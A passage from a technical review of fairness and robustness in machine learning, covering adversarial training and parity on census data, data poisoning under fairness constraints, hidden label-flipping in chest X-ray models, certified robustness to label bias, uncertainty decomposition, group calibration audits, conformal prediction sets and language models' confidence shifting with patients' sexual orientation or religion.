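| Fewest errors | 1.66 | 4.8% | 12.1% | 12.3% | 17.9% |
| Fewest errors under attack | 1.92 | 2.8% | 14.9% | 7.8% | 21.5% |
| Equal errors | 1.33 | 9.1% | 9.1% | 20.2% | 13.9% |

The attacker shifts benign scores up and malignant scores down, so the most robust threshold is the best one for two distributions with means of 0.5 and 3.5. The benign scores are tightly packed, so after the shift more benign than malignant scores lie near the old threshold of 1.66. Raising the threshold therefore prevents more errors on benign lesions than it adds on malignant ones. The average error on unaltered lesions rises only from 8.5% to 8.8%, but the gap between the two classes' error rates grows from 7.3 to 12.1 points.

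Xu and colleagues proved that the boundary moves in this direction for linear classifiers with any number of such measurements. Their experiment does not fully match the theory, which predicts that accuracy on unaltered inputs rises for the easier class. In the experiment, it fell even for cars, the easiest class in ordinary training.

The same pattern has appeared in other tests. *GF-Score* (2026), which presents a method for measuring such gaps, cites earlier experiments in which accuracy under attack varied by more than 30 points between classes. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) reports gaps between classes across datasets, network designs and training settings, and attributes them partly to classes that look alike. Giving the weaker classes more weight in training reduced overall accuracy or robustness.

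### Equal errors can bring cases closer to the boundary

The last row of the table shows a conflict in the other direction. Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, studied the same kind of two-class problem and treated each class as a group. They proved that the threshold with equal errors and the most robust threshold lie on opposite sides of the ordinary threshold, provided the attacks are not too large and the spreads are not too different.

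The reason is simple when the classes are equally large. If each has an error rate e, the share of all cases below the threshold is

½(1 − e) + ½e = ½

The threshold is therefore the median of the data, and no other point has a smaller average distance to all the cases. In the example, the attack turns 8.0% of all predictions from right to wrong at the equal-error threshold, compared with 6.6% at the ordinary threshold and 5.8% at the most robust one. The attack also makes the error rates at the equal-error threshold unequal, at 20.2% for benign lesions and 13.9% for malignant ones, a slightly larger gap than at the ordinary threshold.

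Tran and colleagues found the same conflict in neural networks trained on images, with several methods of making a model fairer. In one example from UTKFace, a small change to a photograph altered the age predicted by the network trained for fairness but not the age predicted by the ordinary network.

Their proof assumes that the group and the label are the same. In a hospital, both skin-tone groups contain benign and malignant lesions, and equalizing their error rates does not necessarily push the threshold towards the median. Nanda and colleagues draw two equally accurate lines, one of which is equally robust for both groups, so the conflict is not inevitable. Developers have to measure whether fairness training makes their particular model easier to attack.

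### A test with census records

Classes of photographs are also a poor guide to what happens to groups of people. Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, therefore tested adversarial training on Adult Income, a widely used set of census records. They trained a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features, and a small neural network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, using three random splits of 45,222 records for each. Neither model received a person's sex as an input. The attack could change six numerical fields, such as age and weekly working hours, by up to 0.3 standard deviations each.

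Some models were also trained with a parity budget, which limits how far the average predicted probabilities for men and women may differ. The results below are for a budget in the middle of the range tested. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy for high earners and the accuracy for everyone else, and a positive difference means a higher rate for men.

| Training | Balanced accuracy: unaltered / attacked | Demographic parity difference: unaltered / attacked | Equal opportunity difference: unaltered / attacked |
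|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, ordinary | 76.5% / 64.1% | 19.0 / 23.9 points | 12.2 / 14.0 points |
| Logistic regression, adversarial | 74.0% / 71.9% | 18.5 / 19.2 points | 17.3 / 16.1 points |
| Logistic regression, adversarial with budget | 69.1% / 67.3% | 9.1 / 9.2 points | −3.0 / −2.7 points |
| Neural network, ordinary | 78.3% / 62.8% | 18.6 / 24.2 points | 8.0 / 6.4 points |
| Neural network, adversarial | 77.5% / 74.2% | 18.3 / 18.9 points | 8.7 / 9.9 points |
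| Neural network, adversarial with budget | 74.3% / 71.1% | 10.0 / 9.6 points | −8.7 / −9.8 points |

The attack widened the parity gap of the ordinary models by 4.9 and 5.6 points. Adversarial training removed 85.7% of this increase for the logistic regression and 89.5% for the network, but it barely changed the gap of about 19 points that both models had on unaltered records.

According to Rivas and Frank, earlier work on the same data by Sooksatra and Rivas (2021) found that adversarial training can increase a measure of unfairness based on equalized odds. The new results are compatible with that finding. Under the strongest attack, the equal opportunity difference was 0.9 to 3.8 points larger after adversarial training than after ordinary training in all six paired runs. These runs cover only three splits of one dataset, so the evidence is limited.

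The logistic regression's results by sex resemble those for cats and cars. Adversarial training stopped the attack from widening the parity gap, but its effect on accuracy was worse for women than for men. On unaltered records, it lowered balanced accuracy by 4.7 points for women and 2.0 for men. Under the strongest attack, it raised balanced accuracy by 3.8 points for women and 9.9 for men. Whether adversarial training widens the gap between groups therefore depends on which gap one measures.

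### Why a smaller parity gap reversed the other gap

Compared with adversarial training alone, the budget cut the parity gap under attack by 52% for the logistic regression and 49% for the network. It also lowered their balanced accuracy by 4.6 and 3.1 points, respectively. The average equal opportunity difference reversed, so the models now correctly identified a larger share of the high-earning women than of the high-earning men.

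Simple algebra explains how this can happen. For each group a, let πₐ be the share of people who really are high earners, TPRₐ the share of those whom the model finds, and FPRₐ the share of the others whom it wrongly predicts to be high earners. The rate of positive predictions is then

PPRₐ = πₐ · TPRₐ + (1 − πₐ) · FPRₐ

Write 0 for men and 1 for women. Subtracting the women's rate from the men's, then adding and subtracting π₀ · TPR₁ and (1 − π₀) · FPR₁, gives the identity of Rivas and Frank:

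PPR₀ − PPR₁ = π₀(TPR₀ − TPR₁) + (1 − π₀)(FPR₀ − FPR₁) + (π₀ − π₁)(TPR₁ − FPR₁)

The left side is the demographic parity difference. On the right, the first term contains the equal opportunity difference, the second contains the difference in false positive rates, and the third contains the difference in the share of people who really are high earners. The third term would remain even if the model had the same true positive and false positive rates for both sexes.

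The published rates imply that about 31% of the men and 11% of the women in these data are high earners. The terms for the logistic regression on unaltered records are then as follows.

| Source of the parity gap | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with budget |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in high earners found | 5.4 points | −0.9 points |
| Difference in false positives | 5.4 points | 1.6 points |
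| Difference in actual high earners | 7.6 points | 8.4 points |
| Parity gap (before rounding) | 18.5 points | 9.1 points |

The third term did not shrink, because the budget cannot change how many men and women earn more than $50,000. Full parity would require the other two terms to add up to about −8 points. The model would have to identify a smaller share of the high-earning men than of the high-earning women, give men fewer false positives, or both. At the tightest budget, the logistic regression's parity gap under attack was only 0.25 points, but its equal opportunity difference was −19.9 points and its balanced accuracy was 59%.

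Most of the change came from a fall in the share of high-earning men whom the logistic regression identified. With the middle budget, that share fell by 15.8 points on unaltered records, while the share of high-earning women rose by 4.5. The combined change of 20.3 points exceeded the original gap of 17.3, so the model now identified a larger share of the women. The point of reversal varied between runs. Under the strongest attack, one of the three logistic regressions with this budget still identified a larger share of the men.

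In general, demographic parity does not limit how large the equal opportunity difference can be. Suppose half of each group are high earners, and a model classifies everyone in the first group correctly and everyone in the second group incorrectly. Both groups would have a 50% rate of positive predictions, but the equal opportunity difference would be 100 points because the model would identify every high earner in the first group and none in the second.

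Rivas and Frank did not test the parity budget without adversarial training, so their experiment can't separate the two effects. But the identity applies to any classifier, so a lender that adopts a parity target should expect the same pressure on the other rates wherever the share of people who repay differs between groups.

### Altered training data and fairness constraints

Someone who can influence the training data can change a model's predictions without altering its inputs. In *On Adversarial Bias and the Robustness of Fair Machine Learning*, Chang, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of adding training records to make a model worse. They used data on Black and White defendants scored by COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. Some of their models had to satisfy equalized odds on the training data, either approximately or exactly. The adversary chose which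 genuine records to add and, in a stronger version of the attack, could also change their labels.

The table compares racial gaps in error rates on unaltered test data. Each figure is the larger of two gaps, one among people with positive labels and the other among people with negative labels. The extra records equal 10% of the original training set, and their labels are genuine.

| Training | No extra records | Random extra records | Records chosen to do harm |
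|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 21 points | 19 points | 26 points |
| Gap of at most 1 point in training | 6 points | 11 points | 37 points |
| No gap in training | 7 points | 13 points | 53 points |

The constraint worked without interference, but adding harmful records made the constrained models less fair than models with no constraint. They also lost more accuracy. When the extra records amounted to 20% of the original data, the constrained models were hardly better than always predicting the more common outcome.

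A few odd records from a small group have little effect on the average error, so an ordinary model can ignore them. A fairness constraint requires the model to keep the two groups' error rates similar, so each record from the small group counts for more. If those records are misleading, the model may have to make more errors in the large group to match. This happened in the experiment, where the White majority lost more accuracy in the constrained models and the Black minority lost more in the unconstrained one.

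The size of these effects depends on the set-up. Chang and colleagues first removed records that a model found hard to predict from the training and test data, because accuracy on the full data was close to that of a constant guess. Their adversary also knew the clean training data and the fairness constraint. A fairness constraint can help when errors in the data have a more regular pattern. They cite a proof by Blum and Stangl that training with an equal opportunity constraint can recover the best classifier from data that under-represent or mislabel a group, given unlimited data and errors spread evenly within that group.

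### A hidden rise in missed diagnoses

The same kind of interference can harm one group of patients and leave the overall results almost unchanged. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024) trained networks to detect signs of pneumonia on 26,684 chest X-rays. In each experiment they chose one group by sex, age or both, and relabelled between 5% and 100% of its positive training images as negative. The test labels stayed correct.

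The networks missed more cases in the targeted group, with little effect on their overall performance. When Kulkarni and colleagues relabelled 75% of the women's positive images, the miss rate for women rose significantly, but the AUROC for women did not change significantly. This can happen because AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients. If the scores of all women fall by a similar amount, their order stays the same, but more women with pneumonia fall below the threshold for a positive prediction.

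This fits Jones and Glocker's finding that wrong labels do more damage when a model can tell the groups apart, as it can with sex on chest X-rays. When groups look alike on an X-ray, relabelling one group had more effect on the other. For example, relabelling images of patients aged 60 to 80 also affected predictions for those aged 40 to 60.

Comparing the groups may not reveal the problem either. Patients under 20 started with a lower miss rate than patients overall, and their rate became higher only after Kulkarni and colleagues had relabelled more than half of the group's positive images. At some point before that, the two rates were about equal, so an auditor who looked only for gaps would have found none, even though the model was missing many more young patients than it would have with correct labels.

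The harm to women also appeared in two outside collections totalling more than 400,000 X-rays. There was no such test for patients under 20, because these collections contain almost nobody of that age. Kulkarni and colleagues' main network was slightly more sensitive to altered labels for women than for men, but two other network designs showed the opposite. The experiments are therefore good evidence that altered labels can selectively harm one sex, but only weak evidence about which sex is more at risk.

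The same pattern could arise without an attacker if a hospital's labels came from a faulty program that extracts diagnoses from written reports, or from doctors who overlook a disease in one group. As with the missed melanomas, a test would reveal the harm only if its own labels were more reliable.

### Proving that wrong labels would not matter

In most datasets nobody knows which labels are wrong, but researchers can still ask whether a few wrong labels could have changed a given person's prediction. Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021) did this in *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* for models that sort people by a series of yes-or-no questions. They call a prediction robust if it would stay the same no matter which training labels were changed, up to a chosen number.

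With up to ten wrong labels, 1,000 records have more than 10²³ possible versions, too many to train a model on each, so Meyer and colleagues calculate with ranges instead. Suppose a branch of the tree contains 100 people, 60 of whom are recorded as having reoffended, so the model predicts reoffending. If up to 8 labels are wrong, the true number is between 52 and 68, and the prediction stays the same. If up to 12 are wrong, the range is 48 to 72, and the prediction could change. The method also checks whether wrong labels could change the questions used to split the data. Because the ranges can be wider than necessary, a prediction the method can't certify may still be robust.

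On the COMPAS data, Meyer and colleagues allowed 0.4% of the labels to be wrong, about 18 of 4,629. They could certify that the prediction would stay the same, whichever labels were wrong, for 50.4% of White women, 38.8% of White men and no Black people. Changing labels at random also changed more predictions for Black people than for White people, so the certification method alone does not explain the gap. They attribute the gap to the decision tree's main split, which separates people who reoffend from those who don't less cleanly among Black people than among White women.

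The result depended heavily on which labels might be wrong, and two assumptions about unequal policing led to opposite conclusions about whose predictions to trust. The first is that heavier policing has led to too many Black people being recorded as reoffenders. If only Black people's positive labels could be wrong, the method certified the predictions for about half of every group when up to 0.4% of labels could be wrong. When up to 1.1% could be wrong, it certified the predictions for 32.9% of White people and no Black people. The second assumption is that lighter policing has let White reoffenders go unrecorded. If only White people's negative labels could be wrong, the gaps nearly disappeared, and Black men had the most robust predictions.

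For linear models an exact answer is possible. Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2022), in *Certifying Data-Bias Robustness in Linear Regression*, start from the formula for a least-squares prediction. For a person with features x, it is

ŷ = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy = z₁y₁ + z₂y₂ + … + zₙyₙ

where X holds the features of the people in the training data and y their labels. Each label yᵢ has a fixed weight zᵢ in this person's prediction. With labels of 0 and 1, changing one label moves the prediction by exactly the size of its weight. To find the worst case for k wrong labels, one picks the k changes that move the prediction furthest towards the other side of the cut-off. If the prediction is 0.56, the cut-off is 0.5 and the largest possible downward changes are 0.03, 0.02 and 0.02, two wrong labels leave the decision unchanged and three reverse it.

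With this method, 85.2% of the predictions on COMPAS were robust to wrong labels in 0.5% of the training data. The earlier method certified only 20.6% of predictions as robust to wrong labels in 0.4% of the data. The earlier method's wide ranges may account for some of this difference, but the two results also come from different kinds of model, so the data alone do not explain the fragility of the tree's predictions.

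Group size also seemed to matter. Meyer and colleagues trained linear models to predict income in five US states. In Wisconsin and Oregon, where the data included very few Black people, predictions for Black people were much less robust than those for White people. In Georgia, Louisiana and Maryland, where the data were more balanced, the gap was small. When only Black people's labels could be wrong, nearly all predictions for White people in Wisconsin became robust, but predictions for Black people became hardly more robust. Results from five states cannot prove that group size is the cause, and Meyer and colleagues present it as a hypothesis.

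They suggest that a human or another model could decide the cases whose predictions are not robust. In Wisconsin, this rule would hand over a larger share of Black people's cases, much as within-group calibration did for group B in the earlier example.

### How likely the changes are

All these tests measure how many predictions a chosen change affects, not how often that change happens. Suppose blurring photographs reverses 10% of the classifier's correct predictions for lighter-skinned patients and 30% for darker-skinned patients. If 20% of the first group's photographs are blurred but only 5% of the second group's, blur reverses 2% of the first group's correct predictions and 1.5% of the second's, so the group with the less robust predictions loses a slightly smaller share of them.

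Some of the changes could hardly occur in practice. The attack on the census records could alter a person's statistical weight in the survey, which no loan applicant controls. It could also change the years of education without changing the recorded degree. The attack searched for errors in either direction, including high earners misclassified as low earners, while a real applicant would only want a better result. An attack that moved predictions in only one direction might produce quite different gaps between men and women.

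Labeling mistakes are more common than attacks, but the share of wrong labels is usually unknown. A hospital could estimate it by having independent doctors relabel a random sample from each group. A certificate that a prediction would stay the same with up to 0.4% of labels wrong is of little use if 5% are wrong, and it does not show that the prediction is correct.

Ordinary variation in inputs is easier to count than deliberate attacks. If a hospital uses a language model to answer patients' messages, it can change the spelling, tone or stated gender in stored messages and record how often the medical advice changes. It can then check how often each variation appears in real patients' messages. The hospital has no comparable sample of deliberate attacks, and attackers may change their methods once they know the defence.

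## Tests on stored data: for which groups models are uncertain

The tests in the last section measured whose predictions changed when an input or a label was altered. A model can also give an uncertainty estimate for an unaltered case, and a hospital that hands uncertain cases to a doctor relies on these estimates. Researchers can use stored cases with known outcomes to check which groups get higher uncertainty estimates, and whether the estimates are higher where the model makes mistakes.

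### Splitting uncertainty into two parts

Suppose the hospital trains M networks on the same photographs. Network m gives a lesion the probability pₘ of being malignant, and p̄ is the average of these probabilities. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, describe the most widely used way to split the entropy H of the average:

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + D

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the expected entropy, the average uncertainty of the individual networks' predictions, and it estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The remainder D measures how much the networks' predictions differ and estimates epistemic uncertainty. An example with two patients and two networks shows the difference.

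| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Total | Expected entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Patient B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

A rule based only on the total treats these patients alike. If the split is right, more training data might make the model less uncertain about patient B but not about patient A. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that measuring further features of a case can reduce even aleatoric uncertainty, so patient A may need a sharper photograph or a biopsy.

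### Uncertainty as a measure of fairness

Kuzucu, Cheong and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty as a Fairness Measure*, proposed comparing groups by these two quantities. They divide one group's average uncertainty by the other's, separately for each kind, and call a model unfair if the ratio is below 0.8 or above 1.2. They split the variance of the label instead of its entropy:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pₘ(1 − pₘ) + variance of the pₘ

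For patient B this gives 0.25 = 0.09 + 0.16, and for patient A, 0.25 = 0.25 + 0.

Three invented datasets show that the new ratios, which compare uncertainty between groups, can fail to match differences in accuracy. In the first, the model was 95% accurate for both groups, but its aleatoric uncertainty was 4.7 times as high for one of them. In the second, accuracy was again equal, but epistemic uncertainty was 2.75 times as high for one group. In the third, accuracy was 74% for one group and 93% for the other, while both kinds of uncertainty differed by 5% or less. The third case is the most worrying for a hospital, because the model makes many more mistakes on one group and its uncertainty estimates don't reflect this.

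The real datasets were COMPAS, the Adult Income census records and D-Vlog, a collection of 961 YouTube videos for detecting depression. A ratio above 1 means more uncertainty for the first group named.

| Data and groups | Accuracy | Epistemic ratio | Aleatoric ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, Black / White | 70% / 68% | 1.55 | 1.46 |
| COMPAS, under 25 / over 45 | 64% / 75% | 4.35 | 3.36 |
| COMPAS, women / men | 77% / 68% | 0.50 | 0.78 |
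| D-Vlog, women / men, sound only | 63% / 75% | 1.38 | 1.32 |
| D-Vlog, women / men, sound and image | 59% / 73% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A plausible cause of the D-Vlog result for sound is that the dataset includes only the first 596 seconds of each video. Women's videos were longer, so more of what they said was left out. But the model that used both sound and image was 14 points less accurate for women and no less certain about them, much like the result on the third invented dataset.

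The Adult results are hard to use. The epistemic ratio was 151 between Black and White people and 521 between women and men, but these are ratios of numbers very close to zero (about 0.0001 against less than 0.000001). The published totals are also smaller than the aleatoric part alone, although the total should be the sum of the aleatoric and epistemic parts.

### Does the split show who needs more data?

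Kuzucu and colleagues interpret high epistemic uncertainty as a lack of useful data for a group. On COMPAS, however, epistemic uncertainty was higher for the larger groups, even though the data include more Black people than White people and four times as many men as women. They suggest that reoffenders and others are unevenly represented within the larger groups, which more data could remedy. But by their own counts, these groups are more evenly split, with reoffenders making up 52% of the Black people and 48% of the men, compared with 39% of the White people and 35% of the women. They did not test their claim by adding records and retraining.

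A simpler explanation may be the way networks compute probabilities. A network converts its raw output, the log-odds, into a probability, which changes fastest around 0.5. If two networks give a person log-odds of −0.5 and 0.5, the probabilities are 0.38 and 0.62, with a variance of 0.015. If the log-odds are 2.5 and 3.5, which are just as far apart, the probabilities are 0.92 and 0.97, with a variance of only 0.0005. A group whose predictions cluster around 50% will therefore tend to show more of both kinds of uncertainty, even if the networks have learned as much about that group as about others.

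Tests on images also suggest that current methods separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty poorly. Mucsányi and colleagues applied the entropy split to twelve methods on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The rank correlation between the two estimates ranged from 0.78 to 0.99. Some correlation is inevitable, because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data, but Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this accounts for at most 0.45. When the two estimates rank cases in nearly the same order, a hospital can't use them to distinguish a group that lacks data from one that has blurred photographs.

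Using a separate tool for each job worked better. When Mucsányi and colleagues paired an ordinary network's uncertainty with a detector of unfamiliar images, the correlation fell to 0.15. However, they had trained the detector on the same kind and strength of image damage used in the test, and its advantage disappeared when the damage was stronger.

The split can also fail because all the networks make the same mistake. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, explain this for models that predict a number together with its noise. Such a model learns the noise from its own errors, so

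estimated noise variance = true noise variance + (systematic error)²

Suppose blood pressure readings in a small group have a standard deviation of 5 around their true mean, and every network predicts 12 too low. The networks will all estimate a standard deviation of √(25 + 144) = 13, and their predictions will match. Their error then appears as aleatoric uncertainty, which suggests that more data would not help, although it might. Jiménez and colleagues produced this pattern with simulated data. Where the true curve was too irregular for their ensemble to fit, the ensemble estimated high noise and low epistemic uncertainty, although the data there contained almost no noise. A spurious correlation could have a similar effect on the skin-lesion classifier. If all the networks have learned to associate rulers with melanoma, they will all classify a melanoma photographed without a ruler as benign.

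Even a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty would not show which data to collect. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with a coin flip, and the example can be adapted to skin cancer diagnosis. Suppose a certain type of mark on dark skin is either always malignant or never malignant, with equal probability, and images of light skin contain no information about which is true. The uncertainty about the next such mark is then one bit, all of it epistemic. A single biopsy of such a mark would remove this uncertainty, but a million more images of light skin would not reduce it.

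In practice, new data usually include a few cases from the rare group. If one new image in 1,000 shows the mark on dark skin, the expected uncertainty is still 0.90 bits after 100 new images and 0.37 bits after 1,000. Young also shows that disagreement within an ensemble can depend on how it is trained. In one setting, doubling the scale of the random starting weights quadruples the variance between the networks, with no change in the data.

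A hospital can test the claim by training one model on half of a group's images and another on all of them, then comparing their error rates. This takes more computing than reading off D, but it directly measures the effect of adding images, which is what the hospital wants to know.

### Why risk estimates are less stable for unusual patients

Small groups do have one problem that more of their own data reliably reduces. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, ask how much a patient's estimated risk would change if the developers had happened to recruit a different sample of the same size. It would change most for patients with rare combinations of characteristics. The formula for fitting a straight line with one predictor x, such as age, shows why:

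Var(ŷ) = σ² · [1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²]

Here ŷ is the prediction, σ² the noise variance, n the number of patients and x̄ their average age. For 1,000 patients with an average age of 60 and a standard deviation of 10 years, the term in brackets is 0.001 for a 60-year-old and 0.017 for a 20-year-old, so the younger patient's uncertainty interval is about four times as wide. This is because a small shift in the slope of the line changes the prediction more the further a patient's age is from the average.

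For more complex models, developers can sample patients from the training data at random with replacement, refit the model and record its new prediction for one patient. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of estimates for that patient. In a simulation by Riley and colleagues with samples of 50 to 5,000 patients, the estimates for a single person could span almost the whole range from 0 to 1 when the sample was small. CRASH, a model for patients with head injuries, gives one hypothetical 54-year-old a 59% risk of death or severe disability and displays an uncertainty interval from 48% to 69%.

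The spread can affect a decision even when the doctor sees only one number. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 5%. His estimated risk is 5.1% from the fitted equation but 4.7% when averaged over all the refitted models.

These intervals reflect only the uncertainty from random sampling. If a model wrongly assumes that age affects risk in the same way in two groups, every refitted model repeats the error, and the interval can be narrow but miss the true value.

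### Audits of calibration by group

Calibration audits compare the risks a model predicts with patients' actual outcomes. They can reveal problems that the AUROC misses, because it measures only ranking. Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking for Skin Cancer*, examined the winning model from a 2020 melanoma competition on 10,982 images. Its AUROC did not differ significantly between men and women, either under or over 50. But a test for miscalibration in any subgroup rejected the hypothesis that the model was well calibrated, and age was the feature most closely linked to the miscalibration, apart from the risk score itself.

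This test trains additional models to predict, from a patient's characteristics, where the stated risk is too high or too low, then checks those predictions on cases not used in the training. Dominique and colleagues set the tolerance to zero, so the result shows that some patients' risks were wrong but not by how much. One of the competition model's component networks received the patient's age as an input. For that network, age was no longer a leading factor in overestimated risk, but on a second set of 603 images age was again a leading factor.

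The second set recorded skin type. Only 22 images, three of them melanomas, showed the fourth of the six standard types, and none showed the two darkest. The melanoma share for the fourth type was 14%, with a 95% interval from about 5% to 33%. An audit with so few cases could miss a very large calibration error.

In clinical risk models, the direction of the gap varies. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements do not measurably improve 30-day ICU mortality prediction* reports calibration gaps of 2.4 percentage points for Black patients and 3.0 points in the opposite direction for patients of other or unknown race. In *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework to a Population Health Predictive Model*, a model predicting unplanned hospital admissions was calibrated slightly better for African American and Hispanic patients than for white patients. Its predictions were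 much too high overall because the team trained it on equal numbers of patients with and without an admission or emergency visit.

Good average calibration within a group can hide errors that cancel out. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* found that the observed number of events matched the predicted number in every race and sex group tested. Errors were still somewhat larger on average for Black patients (1.5 points) than for the other groups (0.8 to 1.2 points).

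Small samples make all such comparisons uncertain. *Same Hospital, Different Outcome* fitted a model to 487 stroke patients in northern Israel. The model predicted 15.6 deaths among Arab patients, of whom 10 died, and 25.4 among Jewish patients, of whom 31 died. The ratios of observed to predicted deaths were 0.64 and 1.22, but both 95% intervals included 1.

Recalibration often helps, but not always for every group. *Cardiovascular disease risk prediction in multi-ethnic Asian populations* reports that a cardiovascular risk score overestimated risk among Chinese and Malay people in Singapore. Recalibration improved the estimates across sexes and ethnic groups in one study population, but in a second population they remained inaccurate for Chinese men and women and Malay women.

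### Closing the accuracy gap can affect the uncertainty

Reducing the accuracy gap between groups may make the uncertainty estimates worse. Mehta, Shui and Arbel (2023), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimates in Medical Image Analysis*, tested this on skin lesions, brain tumours and scores for Alzheimer's disease. They compared ordinary training with data balancing, which trains on equal numbers from each group, and GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimization), which gives more weight to the group with the larger error. They then removed the most uncertain predictions step by step. If uncertainty is informative for both groups, performance on the rest should improve and the gap should shrink.

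With ordinary training on skin lesions, this is roughly what happened for patients under and over 60. Balancing the data narrowed the initial gap but lowered accuracy for both groups, and the gap grew as Mehta and colleagues removed uncertain predictions. The balanced model also did badly on the other tasks. For whole brain tumours, the gap between small and large tumours again started smaller and then grew.

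However, Mehta and colleagues balanced the groups by discarding images, which reduced the training set from 198 to 60 patients for brain tumours and from 603 to 326 for Alzheimer's disease. The smaller training sets may account for some or all of the damage.

GroupDRO used all the images, with mixed results. It did not remove the gap for skin lesions, and on whole tumours it performed about as well as ordinary training. For the Alzheimer's scores, it gave the smallest errors and the smallest gap, and the gap shrank further as the uncertain predictions were removed. The trade-off is therefore not inevitable. Kuzucu and colleagues later cited the study as showing that reducing bias harms uncertainty estimates, but its results do not support so broad a claim. Nobody seems to have repeated the study with training sets of equal size.

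### Prediction sets and equal conformal coverage

The simplest way to build a conformal prediction set is split conformal prediction. For a target of 80%, it works as follows:

1. Set aside some labelled cases that the model has not trained on, here nine.
2. Give each case a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to its true label. A high score means that the model found the true label unlikely.
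3. Sort the scores and take number ⌈(9 + 1) × 0.8⌉ = 8 as the threshold, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
4. For a new patient, list every label whose own score, 1 minus its probability, is at or below the threshold.

This works because the score of a new patient from the same population is equally likely to take any of the ten places when ranked with the nine stored scores. The chance that it is at or below the eighth-lowest stored score is therefore 8 in 10. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, but it may fail in a new clinic with different patients.

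To reach 80% in each group as well, equalized conformal coverage requires a separate threshold for each group, calculated from that group's own cases.

| Group | Nine scores in order | Eighth score | Lowest probability that puts a label in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45, 0.60, 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Darker skin | 0.12, 0.25, 0.38, 0.50, 0.65, 0.72, 0.80, 0.86, 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.14 |

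Suppose the model gives a lesion a probability of 0.56 for melanoma, 0.28 for mole and 0.16 for wart. A lighter-skinned patient's set contains only melanoma, while a darker-skinned patient's set contains all three labels. With a common threshold of 0.85, calculated from all 18 cases, the sets would contain the true label for all nine lighter-skinned patients but only seven of the nine darker-skinned ones.

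The harder group gets larger sets because the model more often gives a low probability to the true labels of its patients, and the threshold must be loose enough to include those labels. The hospital's original two-class classifier is right for 90% of lighter-skinned patients and 78% of darker-skinned ones. If every set held only the predicted label, the sets would contain the true label at these same rates. To reach 90% in both groups, at least 12% of darker-skinned patients must therefore receive the set "malignant or benign". A doctor learns from that set only that the model is unsure, so sets with equal conformal coverage are equally reliable for both groups but less useful for darker-skinned patients.

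Separate thresholds also require at least 19 cases per group for a target of 95%, and far more to be stable. With nine cases, the threshold would be the tenth of nine scores, which does not exist, so every patient's set must contain every label.

*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) tested two language models on medical exam questions. Conformal prediction sets reached their target coverage in every setting, but they were informative only where the model was accurate. Temperature scaling removed most of the calibration error, yet using confidence to select answers helped substantially only for the more accurate model. The Arabic and English questions were different, so the results can't show how much the language itself mattered.

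### When a patient's description changes a language model's confidence

With language models, researchers can change one fact about a patient and leave the rest of the case unchanged. Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Calibrated?*, took 2,364 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and added a sentence about the patient's sexual orientation, religion or both. They asked nine models each question ten times and measured confidence by how much the answers agreed. It was highest when all ten were the same and lowest when they were spread evenly over the four options. The table shows three of the models.

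| Model | Accuracy: no addition / heterosexual / homosexual | Confidence: no addition / heterosexual / homosexual |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 89.2% / 88.4% / 87.9% | 92.7% / 91.9% / 91.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 78.4% / 77.0% / 75.4% | 91.5% / 91.6% / 91.4% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 77.4% / 74.8% / 70.2% | 74.9% / 72.9% / 69.4% |

Describing the patient as homosexual significantly lowered accuracy in seven of the nine models. Describing the patient as heterosexual usually lowered it too, but by less, so part of the effect comes from adding any sentence about sexual orientation. GPT-4.1-mini is the clearest case of misplaced confidence. Its accuracy fell by 3 points but its confidence barely fell, so a rule that sends low-confidence answers to a doctor would send few additional ones.

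OpenBioLLM-70B, a model trained for medicine, failed in a different way. Its average confidence fell nearly as much as its accuracy, so the two remained close, but its confidence did not fall enough on the answers it got wrong. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and correctness (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), rose by 32%, compared with 13.5% for the heterosexual version. The AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, fell from 0.90 to 0.87.

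Testoni and Calixto say that combining sexual orientation with religion often did more harm than either alone, though this was true of only some models. For Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, a smaller medical model, accuracy fell by 2.4 points for "homosexual", 1.1 for "Catholic" and 5.6 for the two combined. For OpenBioLLM-70B, it fell by 7.2 points for "homosexual" and by 2.7 when the patient was also Muslim.

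The problem also appeared when GPT-5.1 had to answer in its own words rather than by multiple choice. Its accuracy fell by 3.8 points for homosexual patients and 0.6 for heterosexual ones. In one case, it replaced the correct explanation for a patient's kidney failure, liver disease, with one involving HIV. Nothing in the case supported this, but the model remained highly confident. Sexual orientation can be clinically relevant, so removing it from the notes is not a simple solution.

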